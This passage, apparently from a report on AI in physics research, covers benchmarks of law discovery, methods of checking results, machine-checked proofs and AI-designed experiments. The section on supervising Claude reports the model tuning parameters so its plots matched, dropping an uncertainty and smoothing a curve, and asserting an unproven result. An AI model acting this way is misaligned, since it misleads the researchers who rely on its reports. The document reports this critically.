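The models kept falling back on real physics. In four of its five attempts at the F = mv world, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to Newton's law even though the observations contradicted it. In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but 23 predictions had the wrong size. The typical mistake was to assume that a hidden energy shrinks by 1% per second. Because a flywheel's speed is proportional to the square root of its energy, a model that assumed this would predict that a wheel slows from 200 to 121 radians per second in 100 seconds, when the right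 answer is 73. The observations included a spinning top whose behavior ruled out this assumption.

The models usually failed to catch their errors. Among attempts with at least one error, they reported no errors in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World. This matters for theory building because a theorist's first equations are often wrong, as Einstein's were.

Some of the failures, however, were due to flaws in the test. One question in the world of Aristotle is about how a feather would fall in a chamber without air, and the expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist. Aristotle believed this, but none of the 12 observations implies it. They suggest that things fall faster through thinner substances, so a careful reasoner would expect the feather to drop quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that it would fall straight down, and failed. An attempt could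 also fail for using a forbidden word such as "density", even to say that the concept did not apply.

Decay World has a deeper flaw because its rule contradicts itself. Zhang says that gravity works normally there. Under normal gravity, a marble in a circular orbit speeds up by about 0.5% for each 1% the radius shrinks, so its radius and speed cannot both decrease. A model might reasonably assume that the marble experiences the same drag that would slow a free ball by 1% per second. It would then calculate that a 1-metre orbit shrinks to 0.30 metres in a minute, whereas the answer key gives 0.55. Only 15 of the 60 numerical predictions concerned the orbit, though, so at least 8 of the 23 wrong ones have another cause.

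### Limits of the AI, the tests and the data

In these tests, models drift back to the physics they learned in training and overlook their own mistakes. Both tendencies would hinder attempts to replace accepted physics. OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 models by September 2026, so the scores are probably out of date.

None of the tests supports Zahavy's stronger claim that language models cannot invent axioms at all. The historical models were too weak to do much physics. The tests in invented worlds mostly required induction, because the rules were almost explicit in the observations. No one has yet tested a strong model whose training data didn't contain the answer, and the shortage of old text may make such a test impossible for general relativity.

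Ordinary physics tests have also understated what models can do. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on six widely used tests and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, and correcting the questions raised scores to as much as 94%.

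Shalyt and colleagues suggest that perhaps people can't find the next general relativity either, because the remaining theories are too complicated or impossible to test. If AI systems could invent simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover old ones without having seen them, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle would more likely be physics itself. So far AI has done neither, so its failure to find new frameworks cannot yet count as evidence about nature.

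In quantum gravity, there is good reason to think that the data limit progress. Its effects should become strong at energies of about 10¹⁹ GeV, but collisions at the LHC reach only about 10⁴ GeV. By the same rough rule as for heavy particles, quantum gravity would change those collisions by about one part in 10³⁰. Even if an AI proposed the right theory, colliders could not distinguish it from its rivals.

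New frameworks can also come from fields other than gravity. Shalyt and colleagues put Giorgio Parisi's theory of spin glasses in category C, for example. Spin glasses are disordered magnetic materials that physicists can study in a laboratory. If an AI invents a new framework, physicists are more likely to be able to confirm it in a field like this than in gravity.

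## Checking a result before anyone runs an experiment

An AI system can produce a new formula in minutes, but testing it in a laboratory may take years, so physicists first look for mistakes without running an experiment. Their main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, are units and limiting cases, agreement with known results, independent recalculation, simulation, and a proof that a computer verifies step by step.

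### Units and limiting cases

The formula for the period of an orbit given earlier ignores the mass of the orbiting body, which causes a noticeable error for the Moon, since it has 1.23% of the Earth's mass. Suppose a physicist asks an AI system for a correction and gets four versions of

period² = 4π² × a³ / (G × X)

where a is the distance between the two bodies, G sets the strength of gravity, and X combines the larger mass M with the smaller mass m.

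The first check is whether the units match. a³ is in cubic metres and G is in cubic metres per kilogram per second squared, so a³ / G is in kilograms times seconds squared. The left side of the equation is in seconds squared, so X has to be in kilograms. One of the four versions has X = M × m, which is in kilograms squared, so it must be wrong.

A limiting case is an extreme situation where physicists already know the answer. As m shrinks to zero, X must become M, because the simpler formula is correct there. The other three versions all pass. A related check uses symmetry. Each body orbits the other, so swapping the two masses can't change the period, and this rules out X = M + 2m. But √(M² + m²) passes every one of these checks and is still wrong:

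| X | Units | m shrinks to zero | Swapping the masses | Predicted month (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M × m | fails | fails | passes | none |
| M + 2m | passes | passes | fails | 27.12 |
| √(M² + m²) | passes | passes | passes | 27.45 |
| M + m | passes | passes | passes | 27.28 |
| Observed month | | | | 27.32 |

The correct version is M + m, and most of the remaining difference comes from the Sun's pull. Singling out this version required a measurement that astronomers already had, the length of the month.

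Checking units can't catch a wrong pure number, such as 4π instead of 4π², or a wrong sign, such as M − m instead of M + m. Checking the limit where m goes to zero catches the wrong number but not the wrong sign, because M − m and M + m both become M.

### Supervising Claude on a real calculation

The next check is agreement with known results, as in comparing the formula with the month. Physicists did the same when they tested the gluon formula against the soft theorem. Passing this check is weaker evidence when the formula comes from a language model, because the model was trained on the known results. Liu and colleagues tested language models on quantum field theory and found that the stronger ones seldom apply the wrong physics, but still miscalculate, answer a different question, or give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for.

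In *vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz writes about supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to repair the prediction there. Schwartz gave Claude only text instructions and chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts.

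After three days, Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. In one plot, it had left out a source of uncertainty that it considered too large and then smoothed the curve. It had also claimed, without deriving it, that one contribution grows linearly, when it grows quadratically. When asked to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

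The worst error was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz himself did not spot the problem right away. He spent hours making sure it was wrong, and Claude then fixed it after a short instruction.

Every simple check Schwartz asked for exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. One check is that a prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. Another is that the new formula must agree with the ordinary approximation wherever that approximation works. Claude did not know which checks to make, but it carried out each one in about five minutes.

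Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini recalculate Claude's results. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, and none could sort out a stray log(4π), a pure number that a check of units can't detect. Three checkers that each miss an error one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but could all miss it almost one time in ten if they learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks.

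Simulation can test a formula in conditions that no simple limit covers, as long as the simulated laws are right. An early plot showed excellent agreement between Claude's theory and simulated collisions. But a match means little if the people or AI doing the calculation could adjust it until it fitted. ATLAS avoided this problem by freezing its selection rules.

Opus 4.5 is now an old model. On Liu and colleagues' test, its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 85%, and Opus 5.5 scored 99%. Still, a model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the strongest model "proved" false statements about 29% of the time. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five of the proofs are probably correct, but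 experts found an error in one that the company had been confident about.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In Lean, the model can't talk its way past the checker. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, show how this works with kinetic energy, the energy of motion. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. They then define its kinetic energy as

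E = ½ × m × v²

and state a theorem, that E is never negative. Lean checks that ½ and m are positive and that v² can't be negative, so their product can't be negative either. It accepts the proof.

If someone had typed ⅓ instead of ½, Lean would still have accepted the proof, because the theorem would remain true. Lean also cannot detect that the formula becomes inaccurate near the speed of light. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the physics the author intended, and whether the assumptions suit the real system. Lean checks only the first. The second takes human judgment, and the third may take an experiment.

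Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this error at a glance, but the Lean statement of one famous theorem about finite groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

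The biggest test so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. OpenAI had withdrawn only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but after one day experts had not had time to read most of them.

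About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three that were withdrawn did. This is encouraging because Lean catches sign errors. It also rejects proofs with missing steps, which were common in the derivations GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Zhang and colleagues.

But the Lean code attached to a paper may not prove the paper's main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always proves the main result, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed it.

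Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, and running a proof through separate checking programs reduces that risk.

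### How far formal proof reaches in physics

Mathematicians have much more existing work in Lean to build on than physicists do. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contained 289,120 theorems in September 2026. Its physics counterpart, Physlib, covers basic material such as electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Researchers have also used Lean to construct a quantum field in four dimensions whose particles don't interact. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, which appeared less than two weeks after Krippendorf and colleagues' paper, went much further because the particles in Yang–Mills theory do interact.

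Formalizing older work has already exposed a mistake. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard 2006 paper to Physlib. The 2006 paper covers an extension of the Standard Model with two Higgs fields and gives a condition for the energy of those fields to have a minimum. Without a minimum, the theory is unstable.

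The energy depends on how the two fields combine, which works like a direction, and on their overall strength K. In each direction it is

energy = J₂ × K + J₄ × K²

where J₂ and J₄ are fixed numbers for that direction. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂² / (4 × J₄). With J₂ = −0.1 and J₄ = 0.0001, that is −25. In another direction, with J₂ = −0.01 and J₄ = 0.00000001, it is −2,500. If this continues from one direction to the next, every direction has its own lowest energy, but there is no lowest energy overall. A correct condition has to rule this out.

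Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a theory can meet the 2006 condition and still have no lowest energy. The mistake affects only cases on the boundary between stable and unstable, and he doesn't expect it to change many later results. But he had picked the paper partly because it seemed unlikely to contain an error, and it was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalize. This suggests that published physics contains more such errors, though one case can't show how common they are.

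Much of physics is hard to formalize because papers often leave out steps, rely on unstated conventions, or use an approximation without saying exactly when it holds. Theories built by fitting formulas to data are harder still, although researchers can sometimes prove how large an approximation's error can be. Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI is much better at proving a given statement than at choosing good definitions. It sometimes names a theorem after a physical law when the proof only unpacks a definition that already contained the law. One of the three researchers works for a company that sells formalization tools and another started Physlib, so these criticisms run against their interests.

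### Whether agents act on contrary evidence

A proof is valid however the model found it. But no proof can settle a hypothesis or an analysis of data, so it matters more there whether the model took account of the evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In one task, an agent had to work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. In another, it had to identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a simulated solution.

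The researchers then studied a sample of traces, the written records of the agents' reasoning. A language model labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and linked the steps that depended on one another. It agreed with human experts on about 96% of labels in a smaller sample. In 68% of traces, an agent collected a result and carried on without using it. In 26%, an agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it, and in only 7%, an agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways.

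These results are weak evidence about current systems, because the models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. A trace also shows only what a model wrote down, and the model may have used evidence without mentioning it. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside a similar count from the notebooks of human scientists, who also set aside awkward results.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models and that better software around them won't fix it. The two kinds of software they tried made almost no difference. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. Its agents never explicitly revised a belief when they followed only a plan, but they did when a protocol made them link each change of belief to a piece of evidence. This makes the reasoning much easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that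 the conclusions are more often right.

### Results that physicists cannot follow

Some results pass the checks even though nobody understands them. Physicists still could not fully follow the Yang–Mills proof weeks after its release, and a neural network can predict measurements accurately without giving any formula. Physicists disagree about whether a correct prediction without an explanation counts as a discovery.

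One argument against relying on prediction alone is that physics aims at more than prediction. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes it as a field unified by the goal of explaining the natural world. A stronger, practical argument is that an explanation usually shows where a prediction will stop working. Kepler's rule fails for Jupiter's moons, and Newton's theory shows why. Someone who had only the rule would not know to expect the failure.

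On the other side, *a parable of explainability* points out that physics is already a black box to almost everyone. Most people trust it because its predictions are accurate, and they take specialists' word that they understand it. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, quotes David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, who thinks it matters more that others can reproduce a result than that they can interpret it. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel argues that people could verify even a fully autonomous AI's work by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions.

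History supports part of this view. Physicists credit the discovery of superconductivity to the experimenters who observed it in 1911, although theorists didn't explain it until 1957. So a confirmed prediction should count as a discovery even before anyone explains it, and the explanation should count as a further discovery that may be more valuable. The comparison with the public's trust in physics is weaker, because specialists who understand a theory can warn everyone else about its limits. If nobody understands a result, the only way to find its limits is to keep testing it.

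### Who pays for the checking

Checking has become the slow part of AI-assisted science, according to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026). Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 theories and 10 are right. A check that passes every right theory and 5% of the wrong ones leaves 10 right and about 50 wrong. A second, independent check of the same quality leaves 10 right and two or three wrong. If the first check takes a computer a minute and the second takes an expert a day, running the computer check first reduces the expert time from 1,000 days to about 60.

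Checks used in practice also reject some correct answers. The faulty physics tests mentioned earlier did so until experts corrected them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

The people who generate candidate results often leave the checking to others. Krippendorf and colleagues note that an argument an AI generates in minutes can take an expert days to check. At two days each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician more than six years. An association of mathematicians that opposes AI's growing role in the field complained that nobody had asked for this work, and the mathematician Terence Tao shared its statement.

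When an author uses AI to write formal proofs quickly in Lean, reviewers and library maintainers also often spend the time that the author saved. They get little credit for this work because credit goes mostly to new results, which AI has made easier to produce. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize mathematics but warn that rushing it would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

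The preprint site arXiv has tried to shift some of the work of checking back onto authors. Malone reports that it now bans people for a year if they upload papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. This catches only careless authors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a well-written paper can still contain a basic error that takes an expert a long time to find. *K2-Horizon* introduces a test of how well AI systems find such errors, using corrections that mathematicians later made to their own papers.

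Another approach uses people only where a computer can't replace them. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* proposes a system in which a person approves or rejects each assumption and Lean checks everything derived from the approved ones. This would save a great deal of reading, but it works only if the person can judge the assumptions, and some assumptions about nature can't be judged without an experiment. Theories that depend on those join the backlog of hypotheses waiting to be tested.

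## Choosing and designing experiments that people run

An AI system can design an experiment and leave people to build it and take the measurements. Physicists have used software this way for about ten years, mainly to design instruments whose physics they already understand. Choosing measurements is harder when nobody knows the underlying law, and two studies from 2026 tested how well language models do this.

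### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space and time that stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, first detected one in 2015. Each observatory sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the returning beams. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

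In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector designs. Mario Krenn's group uses software to design experiments, and Rana Adhikari led the team that optimized LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s. Their search needed a target, a simulator, a score and an optimization method.

The target was a range of frequencies, such as the 200 to 1,000 Hz expected from exploding stars. The simulator was Finesse, a program that computes how light behaves in a given arrangement of lasers and mirrors. From its output the researchers calculated a score, where lower is better:

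score = average of log(noise / response) over 100 frequencies + penalties

The response is how strongly the detector's output changes when a wave passes, so noise divided by response gives the weakest wave the detector could pick up. The penalties ruled out designs whose light would be intense enough to harm the mirrors or the sensor. When the researchers scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced useless designs that worked only at those exact frequencies.

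The number of possible arrangements made optimization difficult. One laser and three mirrors or beam splitters (which divide a beam in two) can be arranged in 225 ways. Five parts allow about 60,000 arrangements, and eight allow more than a billion. The researchers simulated a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors rather than trying arrangements one by one. The three-by-three version had up to 187 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the same grid can represent a wide variety of detectors, including Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current design.

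The program started from thousands of random settings, repeatedly adjusted them in whatever direction improved the score, and used the best results as new starting points. It also removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers also tuned Voyager's own settings for each target. Any remaining gain therefore came from a new layout:

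| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Best gain over tuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

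(The table adds up to 59 designs, although the paper usually gives the total as 50.)

The average gains are smaller than the best ones. For exploding stars, the best design is only 1.6 times as sensitive on average. For neutron-star mergers, the average is 4.1 times, and a detector with that sensitivity could observe mergers 4.1 times as far away and cover about 69 times as much space. The researchers simplified this design so that they could explain it, but the simplified version is half as sensitive and would cover only about 9 times as much space.

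These figures also leave out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. The design for exploding stars uses the pressure of light on ten-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. The researchers calculated that thermal noise was unacceptably high in designs with short cavities like this one, so they had to search again with longer minimum distances between the parts. The general-use design still needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which describes cooperating AI agents that also design detectors, uses a score with no term for thermal noise either.

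Nobody has built any of these detectors. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of them could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed. Adhikari gives a more modest estimate for LIGO in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, saying the ideas would have made it 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. That would have let it observe a third to a half more space.

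The first designs looked like a mess to Adhikari, and his team needed months to understand one of them. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it, probably using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Thousands of LIGO specialists had passed over the idea, and nobody had tried it.

Simulation takes most of the time in such a search, and a neural network can speed it up. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a network to imitate Finesse, searched with it, and checked the resulting designs in Finesse. For a grid with 169 adjustable numbers, this method reached the same quality in under three and a half hours instead of more than 32, with 2.2 million runs of Finesse instead of 25.6 million.

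### Designs that laboratories have built

Quantum optics experiments can fit on a table, so laboratories have built some of the designs that software found. Krenn's group has mostly looked for ways to produce entangled photons. These photons share a single quantum state, so measuring one lets you predict the result of measuring the other, even if they are far apart. In a simple case, both photons turn out red or both turn out green. With three possible colours, the entanglement is three-dimensional, and so on.

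An early program from the group, MELVIN, tried combinations of optical parts in simulation and reported the ones that produced strong entanglement. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), MELVIN once reported a ten-dimensional state that Krenn thought was impossible with the parts he had allowed. He had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair of photons, but in MELVIN's design the crystal that the photons came from could vary, which gave them another property to share. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) turned this into a general technique and credits MELVIN's output for the idea. Scientific American reports that other teams have since started performing MELVIN's experiments.

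The best-documented case is entanglement swapping. The standard method, proposed in 1993, starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement of B and C destroys both but leaves A and D entangled, even though they have never interacted. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes the group's later program, PyTheus, which found a design that needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong".

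A simplified version shows why it works. Four crystals each occasionally emit a pair of photons, and each crystal sends its pair to a different two of the four detectors: A and B, C and D, A and C, or B and D. The physicist keeps only the runs in which every detector receives one photon, which can happen in two ways:

| Crystals that emit | Photon at A | Photon at D |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | red | red |
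| A–C and B–D | green | green |

The photons at B and C look the same in both cases. If nothing in the apparatus reveals which two crystals emitted, then according to quantum theory the photons at A and D are in a combination of "both red" and "both green". They are therefore entangled, even though no crystal sends photons to both A and D.

Krenn's group confirmed the design with a separate calculation. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* that they had built the experiment and it worked as intended. The software had found a method that physicists had missed since 1993. Accepted quantum theory had predicted the result, so it did not reveal a new law. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the method to more photons and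 more dimensions.

### A model that writes instructions for a whole family of experiments

PyTheus solves one problem at a time, and the number of possible set-ups grows very rapidly with the number of photons. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Arlt, Duan and colleagues looked for programs that would each work for every size. A program that repeats "draw a side, then turn 360/N degrees" N times can draw a polygon with any number of sides. In the same way, one program could describe how to build an experiment for four, six, eight or any larger even number of photons.

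Working out which quantum state an experiment produces is easy, but finding an experiment that produces a given state is hard. The researchers therefore generated 56 million random programs and simulated the first three experiments that each one described. They then trained a model to work out the program from the three resulting states. The model has the same kind of network as a language model, but it learned only from these examples.

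They tested the model on 20 families of states that physicists find useful, giving it the first three members of each. For six families, it wrote a program that also worked for the larger sizes they checked. Researchers already had rules for four of these six, and the other two rules were new. For six more families, the program matched all three examples but produced different states at larger sizes. This is another case of underdetermination, since any three examples fit more than one pattern. The model failed to match even the three examples for the remaining eight families, though some of these may have no solution.

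*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. In April of that year, Gragera Garcés (2026) reported in *Meta-design* that the researchers had checked the new designs only by simulation and that nobody had yet built them.

According to Krenn and colleagues, this kind of search suits problems with a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a clear way to score each design. The need for a simulator is the main limit on discovery, because a program cannot use a simulation of known laws to work out which measurement will reveal an unknown one.

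### Chosen experiments and random ones

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that choose their own experiments can find a law that isn't in any textbook. It simulated 22 worlds with altered laws of motion. In one, attraction fades unusually fast with distance. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and in a third, a force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion.

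In each round, the agent specifies where to release particles, how fast they move and when to measure them. The simulator returns the measurements with some random error. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes only if the program's squared error on new particles is less than 10% of the natural spread in their positions and a language model scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10 against a marking scheme written by experts.

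Eleven models tried each world five times. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Average explanation score (out of 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

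The 26.4% figure is more relevant to research than the 50% figure, because a physicist who received five different laws from five attempts would need another experiment to find out which one was right.

The researchers also ran a version in which the computer chose the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still saw the measurements and proposed laws, so the difference between the versions reflects the value of its choices. Both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments. Opus 4.7 improved with every increase in the number of rounds, and the benefit of choosing its own experiments grew. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 when they had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but its pass rate and explanations hardly improved with more than four rounds.

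Models with downloadable weights did about equally well whether they chose their experiments or the experiments were picked at random. Wiemann and colleagues think the models chose poorly and also could not make use of good data.

An experimenter chooses when to measure as well as the starting conditions. In the world where the force keeps switching, the force is proportional to cos(πt/2). At time 0.1 it is still within about 1% of its initial value, and at time 2 it has fully reversed. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured over long times, noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, and found the law. In another, it measured at short times, settled on a constant force, and then tested that theory at even shorter times. All its measurements agreed with the theory because it was no longer measuring at the longer times where the theory fails.

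### Why prediction and explanation came apart

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a formula early and then refine its numbers, without reconsidering what causes the motion. A flexible formula can fit the motion well without capturing its cause, as ellipses did for the network trained on simulated planets.

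In the world with invisible particles, which contains 20 visible sources and 10 hidden ones, neither model ever proposed that hidden sources existed. Opus 4.7 compensated by strengthening the pull of the visible ones, while GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or made the visible particles follow fixed paths. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

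Sometimes an agent explained the law correctly but predicted badly. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of its five runs, but then failed to predict the motion of a particle heading straight through the source. The predicted force becomes enormous near the source, and GPT-5.5's program handled the passage differently from the simulator.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force of strength 0.16 and predicted the motion almost perfectly, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 because it had missed the unusual field equation behind the force. In two dimensions, one equation of that type gives exactly an inverse-square force of strength 1/(2π), or about 0.159, so the model had probably found the right law and lost marks for not identifying the field equation.

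The researchers had Opus 4.7 classify 50 runs with inaccurate predictions by the main cause of failure. The labels are rough, partly because 30 of the runs were its own. Of those 30, 8 failed mainly because it had not run an experiment that could distinguish between rival hypotheses. In one, it concluded that a property of the particle had no effect on its acceleration, but it had never varied that property alone. Another 3 failed because it misjudged when to stop experimenting. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failed runs, only 1 failed because of poorly chosen experiments, while 9 failed because it never considered the right kind of law.

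### Noticing that something is odd

The agents in DiscoverPhysics were told that they were looking for an unknown law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. Its test, LongChang, places a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and hold. The model can also design tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It is told only to explore freely and report what it learns.

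One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. A discovery counts only if GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, decides that the tested model's report states the law correctly and that the model's own experiments support its claims. Among the 12 models tested in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the others made none.

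The zero scores don't show some differences between the models. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, almost as often as GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra passed that check 97.6% of the time, usually by making careful claims that fell short of the full law, such as establishing that two red balls attract each other without finding how the attraction depends on distance. The requirement for evidence is reasonable, because if a model guesses the right law without testing it, somebody else has to do the testing. But OpenAI made both the judge and the only model that scored above zero, so a second judge would make the ranking more convincing.

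In one scene, a force pushes the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the model pushes or throws anything. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned collision, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

In another scene, two balls swap colours when they collide. A collision between a red and a blue ball would look the same if it flipped the colour of each ball instead, so repeating it could not distinguish the two rules. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped colours and turn blue if each one flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

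Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. Its percentages correspond to three runs in each of the 14 altered scenes, or 42 in all:

| Condition | Discovery rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% | 7 of 42 |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 28.6% | 12 of 42 |
| Unable to build tools | 4.8% | 2 of 42 |
| Up to 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 of 42 |

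The differences are in plausible directions, but each amounts to only a few runs and could be due to chance. Extra turns didn't help because the model usually stopped after about 40 anyway. Yang and colleagues also made three harder scenes by changing or combining earlier laws, and GPT-6 Astra didn't discover the correct laws for any of them.

The ordinary scene contained nothing unusual, but the judge rejected 36.1% of all the models' reports on it for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model inferred that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, and a fair comparison would have started it from rest. In a real laboratory, claims like this could lead people to test effects that don't exist.

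### What the simulated worlds leave out

Both tests leave out many of the difficulties of real experiments. The measurement errors in DiscoverPhysics are random scatter, which an agent can reduce by repeating a measurement. Real instruments also have faults that repetition does not reveal, such as the detector region that distorted the ALEPH analysis of collision shapes. Each simulated law was short enough for a designer to write down, and every experiment was free and instant, unlike real ones. But the simulated worlds are unrealistically hard in one respect, because knowledge of real physics can mislead a model there, as it did in Zhang's invented worlds, while it would usually help in a real laboratory.

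The best current models would also probably score considerably higher on DiscoverPhysics than the models in the published results. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the benchmark's worlds in one attempt, and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. By October, LongChang was already testing newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much of the skill lies in the choice

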